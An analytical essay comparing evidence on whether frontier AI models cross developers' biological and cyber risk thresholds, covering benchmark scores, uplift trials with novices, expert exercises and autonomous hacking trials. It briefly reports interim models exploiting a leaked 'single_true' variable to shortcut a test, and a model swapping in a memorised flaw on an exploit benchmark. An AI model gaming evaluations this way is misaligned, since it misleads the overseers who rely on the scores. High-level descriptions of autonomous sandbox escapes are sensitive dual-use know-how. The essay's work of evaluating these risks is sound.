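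Astra falls short of the expert score on ProtocolQA under either method. This is odd, because the test uses published procedures and the model does well on unpublished ones. Part of the explanation may be that each test's expert score comes from a different small panel, one of nineteen scientists and the other of twelve. The difference in panels also makes it hard to say that a model is "better than experts" at troubleshooting in general.

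Small score differences between models are even less informative. On Anthropic's old version of the VCT, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Anthropic recently updated its version, and the same two models scored 0.55 and 0.59, reversing their order.

The long-term trend is clearer. Götting and colleagues reported a VCT score of 43.8% for OpenAI's o3, a leading model of spring 2025. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, about 61% on both the VCT and an updated version that leaves less room for shortcuts. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes a similar rise across several biology tests, even when refusals count against the models. Recent progress has been uneven, though. GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by about three points on the VCT and did slightly better on a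 test about human pathogens, but did worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio found no "distinct step change". OpenAI kept the new model at High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

OpenAI is also considering retiring both the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench because models may already score too high for the tests to measure further improvement. Anthropic plans to drop the screening test because its grading can reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not produce a functioning virus. Anthropic therefore doubts that the scores predict real-world success well. SecureBio had a similar problem with its own screening test. A version of Astra without biological safeguards gave the first answer to earn full credit, but SecureBio's experts thought the answer might be inefficient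 and unreliable in practice.

Outsiders have often had trouble judging such results. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three companies' reports from spring 2025 against a list of what readers need to know about a test. The report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 criteria for any one test, even counting those it met only in part, and the report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23. OpenAI's account of Astra is fairly good by comparison, since it gives the number of questions and the source of the human mark for each of its four High tests.

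### The objection that answers are not laboratory work

The main objection to all these scores is that answering questions well doesn't show that someone could make a weapon. A novice would have to carry out delicate physical work over weeks or months, notice when something had gone wrong and do it again.

The tests also leave out the work of deciding which details matter, because the expert who writes a troubleshooting question has already put the relevant ones in it. A beginner whose experiment has failed does not know which details matter and may not even know that it failed, so the model has to work from whatever the beginner tells it.

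VCT scores also compare the model on its own with an expert, whereas uplift is what a novice gains from using the model. If the novice cannot use the model's answers, the uplift is small even if the model outscores the expert.

Defenders of the tests can reply that OpenAI chose troubleshooting because books teach that part of laboratory work badly. A novice using a model can describe each failure and get advice at any hour, which a textbook doesn't allow. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some uplift, but it doesn't establish how much. OpenAI acknowledges the limits of its evidence. As a precaution, it treats Astra as High, and it adds that laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion".

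### Trials with people

An uplift trial gives some people a model and others only the internet, then compares their performance. OpenAI published an early one, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, in January 2024. Fifty biologists with doctorates and fifty students did written tasks related to making a biological threat, and half of each group could use GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it.

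Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 found a much larger effect. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and outside graders scored the plans against a detailed rubric. People with only the internet averaged 25%, compared with 42% for those who had Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for those who had Opus 4, both without their usual safeguards. Average scores were therefore about 1.7 times as high with Sonnet 4 and 2.5 times as high with Opus 4, which fits Anthropic's decision to clear only Sonnet 4.

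However, each group had only about ten people, and Anthropic gave margins of 11 to 13 points on each average. Within those margins, the multiplier for Opus 4 could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6. Someone who writes a better plan may also be no more able to carry it out. The trial is decent evidence that Opus 4 helped people write about the task, but much weaker evidence about CB-1.

A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), also found that models help novices. It gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to 2025 models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with a model beat experts who had only the internet. The uplift covers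 a fairly wide range of tasks, and sampling error is unlikely to explain it.

The study also found that the models often did better alone than the novices using them. In those cases, the novices would have scored higher by handing in the model's answer, so they must have asked poor questions, ignored good answers or changed them for the worse.

Only a laboratory trial tests the objection directly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran one between June and August 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted five physical laboratory tasks that together model a procedure used in virology. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, so they could not pick a flattering measure afterwards.

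The main measure was how many people completed the whole workflow. With the models, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), and without them 5 of 76 did (6.6%), so the models made no visible difference. There was no significant difference on any single task either, though the group with models did better on four of the five. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with a model and 55.3% without.

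The researchers then pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI assistance multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The probability that people with models got further through the intermediate steps was 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Hong and colleagues concluded that the models had not substantially increased the number of novices who could complete complex procedures, but had probably helped modestly.

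Exercises with more recent models have mostly involved trained people and written plans. In one, Anthropic paired five biologists with experts in using AI and gave the teams 16 hours to develop a defence against a hypothetical crop disease with Mythos 5.1. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes similar answers from an exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's November 2026 model. In one scenario 13 of 16 people thought they could not have finished in time without it, and in another 14 of 16 did. But no report in the exercise has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

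Self-reports like these should carry less weight than a comparison with people who had no model, because people are not very good at guessing what they could have done without a tool they have just used for two days. The low feasibility scores seem more informative, since they come from graders. They also fit the general pattern that models improve people's plans more than their chances of carrying them out.

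### Why both results can be true

There are several possible explanations for why models beat experts on written tests but help novices little in the laboratory. The implications for the thresholds depend on which one explains most of the gap.

The simplest explanation is that hands-on skill is a separate bottleneck. A model can explain a technique well to someone who still performs it badly. If this explains most of the gap, written scores could keep rising for years without novices getting much closer to a weapon, and developers should give the VCT little weight. It would matter more whether models can guide physical work as it happens, or whether machines can do it instead. OpenAI has started to look at whether machines can do the work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra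 can carry out by itself, using harmless organisms. A simulation leaves out most of what goes wrong with real equipment.

Another explanation is that novices do not know how to get useful help from a model. The finding that models did better on computer tasks without their users supports this directly, since those tasks require no manual skill. Anthropic saw the same problem in its tests of Mythos 5.1. The model tended to offer optimistic plans and understate practical obstacles until challenged. Its errors included quantities wrong by a factor of ten and figures that turned out to be guesses. Experienced users often caught these mistakes, while users without the expertise carried them forward.

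Anthropic also asked some of its science fellows to try to design a dangerous agent with the model. This was a harder goal than the one in CB-1, but the fellows were not weapons specialists, so they were closer than the expert testers to the people CB-1 describes. They found they needed their own subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers. Graders rated their plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the procedures and practical details.

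Anthropic warns that these weaknesses may be worse in the helpful-only version that its testers used. If so, the tests understate what the finished model can do for someone who gets past its safeguards.

If the laboratory trial's result mostly reflects poor use of the models, then models are closer to the thresholds than the trial suggests. A developer could cross one without training a new model, because people learn to ask better questions or a company builds a product that asks the questions for them. A result from novices who had used chatbots for a few months would then soon be out of date. Models that learn to challenge their users' plans would be more useful to honest scientists, but also to everyone else, including people trying to make weapons.

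A third possibility is that the trial's models were too weak. They date from the middle of 2025, and today's models are much better at long tasks in general. But o3 already scored about twice the expert average on the VCT in spring 2025, and models of its generation made no visible difference to how many novices finished. The rise in VCT scores since then, from about 44% to 61%, is therefore a weak reason to expect a different result now. Improvements in reading images, tracking a long project and correcting a user's mistakes could matter more, and the main written tests measure those poorly or not at all.

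The trial tested older models, so it cannot rule out that current ones give novices significant help. Its results are mostly evidence about the generation of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent. If "significant" help means several times as many novices succeeding, the trial suggests that the companies' precaution for that generation was probably a false alarm. The companies could not have known this when they made their decisions, because the trial had barely begun or had not started.

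Finally, the trial may have been too small to detect a real effect. Nine people in total finished the workflow. A rough calculation from those nine gives a 95% range for the completion rate with a model, from about a fifth of the control group's rate to nearly three times that rate. If models had doubled the rate, a trial of this size would still have missed the effect about three times in four. Detecting a doubling in four trials out of five would take about 640 people, four times as many as took part.

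The result makes a very large effect unlikely but hardly counts against a moderate one. About 95% of the people who had mid-2025 models failed, so the models did not make most novices competent. But the result is still compatible with a doubling of the chance of success, and small gains can build up over a long procedure. If a model made success 1.4 times as likely at each of three independent steps, completing all three would be 2.7 times as likely. Whether that would cross a threshold depends on terms the companies have not defined.

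These explanations probably all contribute. The computer-based study is the strongest evidence that poor use of the models matters, because participants using the models did worse than the same models did alone. The fourfold gain on a computer, compared with no visible gain at the bench, suggests that physical skill matters too, though the two studies also differed in other ways. The age of the models is the hardest explanation to weigh and could prove decisive, because nobody can infer a 2026 model's effect on a novice's laboratory work from a 2025 trial.

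### Where this leaves CB-1 and High

There is good evidence that models help novices with reading, planning and computer work. Novices with 2025 models did several times better than novices with only the internet, and the models have improved since. The study by Zhang and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the view that models only repeat what a search engine would find.

The evidence does not show that a current model would enable a novice to make a weapon they could not otherwise have made. The one randomised laboratory trial, which tested older models, found no such effect. Later exercises produced plans that were useful in parts but had serious gaps. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, Anthropic considers the uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to be "limited", and is less sure how much the model might speed up those who already have expertise.

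It is therefore accurate to say that the strongest models cannot be ruled out as having crossed the threshold in biology, but too strong to say that they have crossed it. OpenAI, like Anthropic, uses both kinds of wording. In its system card for Astra, it determines that the model "reaches" High, then writes a few paragraphs later that it is "treating" the model as High. The second wording is more accurate, because passing three of four indicative thresholds, two of them on tests that OpenAI may retire, would be a poor basis for concluding that the model has reached High.

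The case for CB-1 is perhaps a little stronger than the case for High, because of how the two thresholds are worded. Today's models might well meet CB-1 if helping a novice get further through the steps counts as significant help, and even the laboratory trial weakly supports that. OpenAI's definition of High implies that the novice has to end up with the weapon, which nobody has shown for any model. The missing evidence would have to come from repeating the laboratory trial with late-2026 models, more people, and at least one group that had practised using the models beforehand.

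## Biology: whether models can replace rare experts

The later biology thresholds concern new weapons and people who already know a lot of biology. A model reaches CB-2, the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose absence is now the main obstacle to developing new chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic harm. In more concrete terms, Anthropic says such a model would let a well-resourced team take a weapon from design to deployment, a job "that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists".

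In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says a model reaches the Critical level if it either gives an expert enough help to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" or goes through the whole engineering cycle with no human involved.

CB-2 concerns a team that lacks a top specialist, while the first condition for Critical concerns an expert who is already involved. A model that enabled a good virologist to build something new could therefore be Critical without replacing anyone. The second condition goes further than CB-2 because the model must work without any people.

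Neither company has found that a model meets its definition. In November 2026, OpenAI kept GPT-6.2 Astra at High, and Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic's threshold decisions, agreed with this one.

### How Anthropic reworded CB-2

Anthropic introduced the current wording in version 3.3 of its policy. Before that, CB-2 covered assistance to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' documents. The record quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, where Anthropic calls the new wording "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold".

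The new wording probably makes the threshold harder to reach. A model that halves the time a team of experts needs has helped them a great deal but has not substituted for any of them. The new definition also describes the team as well-resourced rather than moderately resourced, which makes the threshold easier to reach because a richer team needs less from a model. But the change from helping experts to replacing the best of them seems much larger.

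Anthropic defends its new threshold by saying that its past arguments for why a model had not crossed the old one would still work. But they would still work even if Anthropic had raised the threshold, because any model below the old threshold would also be below a higher one. To show that it did not raise the threshold, Anthropic would need to show that any model below the new one would also have been below the old one.

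This matters most for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026. Anthropic judged that it did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That would come close to a finding that the model had crossed a threshold about assisting expert-backed teams, but it is compatible with the model not having crossed one about replacing world-leading specialists. Anthropic does not specify in that passage whether the uplift concerns new weapons or known ones, so it is hard to be sure that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold.

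There is still a good case for the new wording. Almost any useful research assistant helps an expert team somewhat, so a threshold based on help depends entirely on how much help counts. People can at least picture a model replacing a specialist, and partly test whether it can.

### OpenAI's tests of biological design

OpenAI thinks that the obstacles to reaching its Critical threshold include creative ideas and the design of new pathogens. Its four current tests cover only design, and only indirectly, by measuring how well a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. Someone who can predict which variant of a protein will work needs less trial and error to find a good one. The three tests that OpenAI introduced with Astra use unpublished data, so a model cannot rely on memorized answers.

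| Test | What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Viral-shell packaging | How well altered shells of a harmless virus, used in gene therapy, package their DNA | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Protein function | How single changes to a well-studied human protein affect its activity | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Cell entry | How well proteins from three bat coronaviruses get into cells, given the receptors of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
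| Virus evolution | Which mutations appear next as a virus of bacteria and a piece of bacterial DNA evolve together | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 |

Astra fell short of every mark. In tests where refusals might have hidden the model's ability, OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version, which scored higher on cell entry and virus evolution.

The misses are hard to compare because each test has its own scale. On the viral shell test, the score measures how closely the model's ranking of 1,100 variants matches the real one, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. A simple, freely available protein model scores 0.288, and Astra scores well above that and fairly close to the mark. On the protein function test, the score is roughly the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions explain.

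Astra's shortfall on virus evolution is larger than it looks because the scale is logarithmic. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over mutations, as is usual, a model that reached the mark would assign about 24 times as much probability as Astra did to a typical mutation that occurred.

Astra clearly improved on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only in protein function, where the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40. Sol had scored 0.529 on viral shells and 0.43 on cell entry, practically the same as Astra. This is mildly reassuring, since Astra was a big advance on Sol in cybersecurity and one might have expected that to carry over to biology.

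How much the missed marks prove depends on how OpenAI set them. For the three new tests, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts and discussed the question internally. For virus evolution, it also calculated the score of a simple forecast based on which mutations had recurred in other runs of the experiment. The viral-shell mark is based on less specific "internal and external expert guidance". OpenAI calls its approach preliminary and says the marks for the new tests are difficult to set.

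OpenAI chose the four marks after asking experts, and none of them is a human score. Its written tests of known biology, by contrast, use marks from panels of scientists who took the tests. Nobody has reported what a world-class specialist would score on cell entry. Astra would already match a specialist who scored 0.40, while a model could pass the 0.75 mark and still be a poor replacement for one who scored 0.90. Missing the marks shows that Astra is below the level OpenAI chose, but that level could be too high or too low.

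Anthropic runs a similar viral-shell test, also from Dyno Therapeutics, with a much lower pass mark. Its model gets no labelled examples and passes if its own reasoning beats a simple use of the free protein model. Claude Mythos 5.1 passed. Astra also beat the free model, though on an easier version of the task with 5,000 labelled examples. Anthropic therefore reports a pass and Astra's developer a fail, but this may be due more to the different pass marks than to differences between the models.

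OpenAI's better argument is that these tasks are narrower than real design. For protein function, OpenAI suggests that a model that does badly on the constrained task probably has limited ability on the open-ended one. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because specialists do not design by prediction alone. They also run experiments and use dedicated software, and a well-resourced team using a model could do the same.

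#### The two retired tests

OpenAI used to run three tests for the Critical threshold, but it has retired two of them. In one, the model had to work out which of five very similar candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one did each time, but OpenAI didn't tell the model that. While reading the test records, OpenAI discovered that some interim versions of the model had inferred that there was only one correct answer from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true".

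The leak would have made guessing much easier. If credit required exactly the right set of binders, random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time with no information about the number of binders, and 20% of the time given that there was only one. The indicative threshold was only 30%. Astra scored 0%, below Sol's 7.6%, and neither result looks like a good measure of the models' knowledge of proteins.

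In the other test, Astra competed with a free design program to design DNA sequences that would attract particular proteins. It won 11.27% of the time, below the threshold of 90%. Another AI model judged the designs, and they were not checked in a laboratory. OpenAI worried that a model might score better by copying the judge's mistakes rather than by understanding biology.

Both marks drew on a survey of 20 experts, but the problems still occurred. OpenAI's earlier conclusions that its models were below Critical therefore relied partly on weak tests. The company deserves some credit for explaining the flaws publicly, and it was already working on replacements before it began testing Astra.

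### Anthropic's comparisons with human experts

Anthropic has the opposite problem, because Mythos 5.1 did well on its automated tests for CB-2. On the RNA design test, Anthropic can compare the model with 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, whom Dyno has tested since 2018. Participants get RNA sequences, each with a number from an unexplained experiment. They predict the numbers for other sequences, then design new sequences to score as high as possible. People had two to three hours, while models had two hours of computing and eight attempts.

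On average, Mythos 5.1 beat three-quarters of the people at design and more than 90% at prediction. One of its eight attempts beat the best human predictor. Anthropic concludes that the model matches the top performers in that job market on such tasks.

Anthropic does not report that the model's average passed the best person's score on either part, and a best-of-eight result favors the model if each person had only one try. The people were strong job candidates working on a puzzle that took an afternoon, whereas CB-2 concerns a handful of world-leading experts and a project that might take years. Anthropic calls the test "necessary but insufficient" as an early indicator. In a longer version, the model had 24 hours of computing and eight graded reports from an older model's attempts. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, which earlier models had not done. Real design work involves repeated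 failure, so learning from past attempts may matter more than a high score on the first.

Anthropic also had experts in weapons defence, virology and biosecurity develop dangerous scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, defined as help that "saves expert meaningful time, fills gaps in adjacent domains". A 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's, and no expert has yet given any model that score. The experts thought the resulting scenarios were largely feasible, but they had guided the model themselves, so this is evidence that it is useful to experts rather than that it can replace them.

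The crop disease exercise tested more directly whether models can replace experts. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using AI. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which reports came from specialists. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure and got the highest score for innovation. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

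That result is striking for a threshold about substituting for specialists, but it comes from only five teams. No team worked without the model, so nobody can tell how much of the gap the model closed. General microbiologists might have done well at the task anyway. People with doctorates in plant disease are also far less rare than experts whose skills only a few people in the world have.

### The four weaknesses

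Since Mythos 5.1 passed the automated marks, Anthropic's case for a no rests on what people noticed when they worked with the model. Anthropic lists four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying:

- The model is weak at open-ended ideas. It recombines published knowledge well, but rarely proposes anything that reviewers find new, and it tends to return to the same design however people prompt it.
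- Its strategic judgment is poor. It builds on the user's framing instead of questioning it, and misses how errors accumulate over a long project.
- It sometimes misstates what earlier research found, in ways that only someone who knows the field would catch.
- It is badly calibrated on technical detail. For example, it gives estimates without any sign of doubt and makes plans that ignore limits on staff or laboratory space.

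Better prompts and software around the model help with some of this, but Anthropic says the gaps in ideas and knowledge remain even after persistent effort.

The new model, Mythos 5.2, saves more labour than Claude Opus 5.5, but the complaints about its judgment are much the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 in the exercises with Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz also quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 overrates the originality of small variations on existing work.

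### Evidence that points the other way

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reports laboratory results for proteins designed by general-purpose models, which worked by reasoning and writing code. Biologists usually give this work to specialised AI. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) attached, with at least one success for each target.

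Specialised models still supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked which designs to test. RFdiffusion, a well-known specialised design tool, had a success rate of 19% in its original paper, although results from different experiments are only roughly comparable. In a second round, GPT models rewrote parts of existing antibodies, which is easier, and about two-thirds of the new versions still attached to their targets. OpenAI's latest internal model also outscored RFdiffusion on a computer benchmark, by 43.7% to 27.8%, but no laboratory has confirmed that result.

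The results add little to what the best-equipped teams can do, because experts could already use RFdiffusion and a protein that sticks to a target is not a weapon. But they reduce the skill a team needs, since one general model can now propose an approach, write the code and explain the outcome in ordinary language. The nonprofit SecureBio had seen signs of this earlier. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that Sol excelled at protein-design workflows and at rebuilding published biological AI tools. On six such tools, Sol reached 69% of the published performance, and a helpful-only version of Astra reached 83%.

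The protein results also show that some of the tests for Critical could detect little. Astra scored 0% at recognising which proteins bind. Less than three months later, OpenAI reported that designs from a model of the same generation did bind, at least when specialised tools chose among them.

Anthropic's behaviour is another reason to doubt that current models are comfortably below CB-2. It gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 wider biology safeguards than weaker models such as Claude Opus 5, without deciding that either had crossed that threshold. Wider safeguards inconvenience paying scientists, which companies seldom do without a reason. In August, Anthropic loosened the restrictions, cutting the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The aim was to reduce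 false alarms, so the change is not much evidence that Anthropic had become less worried about the model. It kept the same arrangement for the November models and offers the version with looser safeguards to biomedical organisations that apply for access (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### Whether "weak at new ideas" is a stable reason

The weakness has lasted through three releases, from Mythos 5 in June to Mythos 5.2 in November. It may also last longer in biology than elsewhere, because a model can check a proof or a program quickly, while a biological idea may need months of laboratory work to show whether it is good. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes AI's slower gains in biology to this dependence on real experiments.

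But models are no longer generally weak at coming up with new ideas. Anthropic reports in its announcement of Mythos 5.2 that the two new models solved two open problems in black hole physics. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5, with only high-level human input, had already trained a model that was 100 times smaller than one recently published in *Science* and outperformed it. If models' biological ideas are weak mainly because feedback is slow, they could improve once models can direct experiments and learn from the results. The work that Axios describes was an early step toward this.

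Some of the other weaknesses look even less likely to last. Invented citations used to be a common complaint, but Anthropic notes that Mythos 5.1 almost never produces them. Misstating the contents of real papers is a subtler version of the same fault, and developers may well train it away too.

A model also may not need original ideas to reach CB-2. A well-resourced team might have plenty of ideas but lack someone who can tell which ones will work. In the crop exercise, a generalist team came first on innovation, but specialists were still better at spotting small technical problems, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had failed to mention. On this evidence, poor judgment is a better reason than lack of originality to conclude that models have not reached CB-2, because a team cannot easily make up for poor judgment by asking the model for more suggestions.

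Judgment is harder to score than knowledge, however, and Anthropic has not made clear what result would count as crossing the CB-2 threshold. Passing its automated marks is not enough, since Mythos 5.1 did so and Anthropic still placed it below CB-2. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and doubts that the present method would catch a sudden improvement in advance. The feasibility score from the team exercises, still no higher than 3 out of 10, would be a natural measure to use, and Anthropic could announce now which score would change its conclusion.

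## Cyber: whether models can attack well-defended systems alone

Cybersecurity testers can let a model attack a real program in an isolated test environment and see whether it gets in, so they mostly agree about what the models did. It is harder to say which systems count as well defended and how many a model must break into to cross a threshold.

### What High and Critical require

In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High capability threshold if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the work of finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. Makers or owners harden a system by setting it up to resist attack, for example by removing features they don't need and adding layers that contain an intruder. An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw.

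OpenAI gives two conditions for Critical, and a model has to meet only one of them:

- The zero-day condition: in many hardened real-world critical systems, and without human intervention, the model can find unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits "of all severity levels".
- The new-attack condition: given "only a high level desired goal", the model can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, from start to finish.

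A model could meet the zero-day condition without taking over a company's network, and it could meet the new-attack condition by combining only known weaknesses in an original way.

OpenAI uses the word "many" only in the zero-day condition and doesn't give a number. One exploit in one browser would not be enough, since the model might have been lucky or that release might have been unusually weak. "Many" can reasonably be read to mean that you would expect the model to succeed if a tester picked a different kind of hardened system. Showing this would take successes against several kinds of target, such as browsers, operating systems, phones and databases, along with a count of the failures.

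Both conditions use the word "hardened", which must exclude something, since almost every widely used product has some defences. On a loose reading, a product counts as hardened even if testers have switched off some of its protections to make the test manageable. On an ordinary reading, it must be the version the public uses, with the standard protections on. On a strict reading, an administrator must also have turned on every optional protection. Since High already mentions "reasonably" hardened targets, Critical presumably needs more than the loose reading. The ordinary reading fits the zero-day condition best, because that condition refers to "real-world" systems.

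A run counts as "without human intervention" if a person chooses the target, starts the run and stops it if something goes wrong, but not if they suggest where to look or warn the model that it is wasting its time. OpenAI's plain-language summary of Astra's abilities is looser, describing the model as working "without a person guiding each step", which would allow a person to guide some steps.

### From High to Critical in seven months

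OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, according to its September statement. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a long simulated attack on a company network, built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI kept its next models at High, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July. In August it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and in September it rated Astra Critical. Two and a half months later it gave the same rating to both of its GPT-6.2 models, including GPT-6.2 Sol from its cheaper line, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

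### Astra's scores on the automated tests

The perfect score that OpenAI announced for Astra comes from ExploitBench, a public test based on 41 already fixed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets the code from before the fix, a short description and the fix itself, and has to produce a working attack. It earns partial credit for 16 kinds of progress, and full credit if it makes V8 run any code the model chooses.

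Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI thinks material memorised in training may have inflated the result. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used it to break in.

The scoring is also generous, because a model gets five attempts at each flaw and one complete success earns full credit. A model that fails fairly often can therefore score 100%. If a model succeeded on 70% of its attempts, independently of each other, it would succeed at least once in five attempts 99.8% of the time, and would get a perfect score on all 41 flaws about nine times in ten.

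To deal with the memory problem, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% on it, according to noze's commentary on the release, *GPT-6 Astra*. The commentary treats the gap between 100% and 39% as a measure of how much the recent flaws matter.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of memory. OpenAI describes the newer result as a rate of complete successes. If 39% is also the share of single attempts that succeeded, and if all the flaws were equally hard, at least one of five attempts would have succeeded on about 92% of them. Real flaws differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower, but the two scores may be much closer than they look.

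While working on the newer flaws, Astra found two zero-days that nobody had put in the test and used them in its attacks. This result is more impressive because Astra cannot have memorised attacks on flaws that nobody had reported.

Astra scored lower on other tests than on ExploitBench, but still far above its predecessor. One of them, ExploitGym, has 869 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. It gives no partial credit, and an AI judge checks that the model used the intended flaw, which closes the loophole Astra found on ExploitBench. noze reports that Astra scored 42.4%.

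SRE-Bench measures whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing the source code its programmers wrote. With four tries at each challenge, Astra solved 99.2% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7%. OpenAI's other tests mostly supply the source code, which the makers of many commercial products keep secret. The result suggests that this secrecy would slow Astra down less than one might hope, but it comes from 19 programs written for the test, and commercial products are often much larger.

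Sandbox Bench is the most direct test of the zero-day condition, since all but one of its flaws are zero-days. Its 22 targets are programs that run other code, read files, or control outgoing network traffic, and they resemble software that OpenAI uses in its own systems. Astra broke 10 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol broke one. Astra did best against the programs that run other code, breaking four of five, but it broke only five of the 14 that read files.

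Ten new break-ins are decent evidence that the model can breach "many" systems, but weak evidence that those systems are "hardened". OpenAI says it doesn't rely on these programs for its security because they are surrounded by further layers. It uses the test to learn which first layers to strengthen.

### The browser and the operating system

OpenAI's evidence about hardened targets comes from trials in which its own security experts tested Astra on widely used products. They gave it a goal, the product's source code, common research tools and web access, and let it run up to 64 subagents, each working on part of the task. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but OpenAI did not let them share ideas or guide the research.

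In the browser trial, Astra found several zero-days and, after 29 hours, combined them into a complete break-in. A browser normally runs web pages inside a sandbox, a sealed compartment that keeps a malicious page away from the rest of the computer. Astra's attack escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours.

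In the operating system trial, Astra started with an ordinary user's permissions and gained full control of a hardened system within 12 hours. An attacker would first need to get a program running on the machine, so this attack would not work on its own against a stranger's computer.

As OpenAI describes them, both trials involved targets that were "hardened" in the ordinary sense. Both attacks were also about as severe as attacks on such products get. The operating system trial fits "without human intervention", and the browser trial fits it fairly well. In the browser trial, a person had to notice that the first browser was not the real thing, which a strict reader could count as intervention, but the experts gave Astra a new target rather than advice on how to break it.

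The evidence is weakest for "many." OpenAI writes that its experts supervised "several" such trials and describes two. It does not give the total or report whether Astra failed in any of the others. Two successes in two trials would mean much more than two in ten. OpenAI also withholds the names of the products because some users may not have installed the fixes yet. This is a good reason, but without the names, outsiders cannot judge how well defended the products were.

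### Irregular's results

The best evidence against the Critical finding comes from Irregular, a security company that tested Astra together with OpenAI. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a set of 226 challenges called FrontierCyber, which uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Nobody plants a flaw for the model to find, though some challenges can be solved with a known flaw. Irregular grouped the challenges in advance by how hard it expected them to be:

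| Expected difficulty | Solved by GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved by Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 challenges) | None | None |
| All 226 | 34 (15%) | 86 (38%) |

Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

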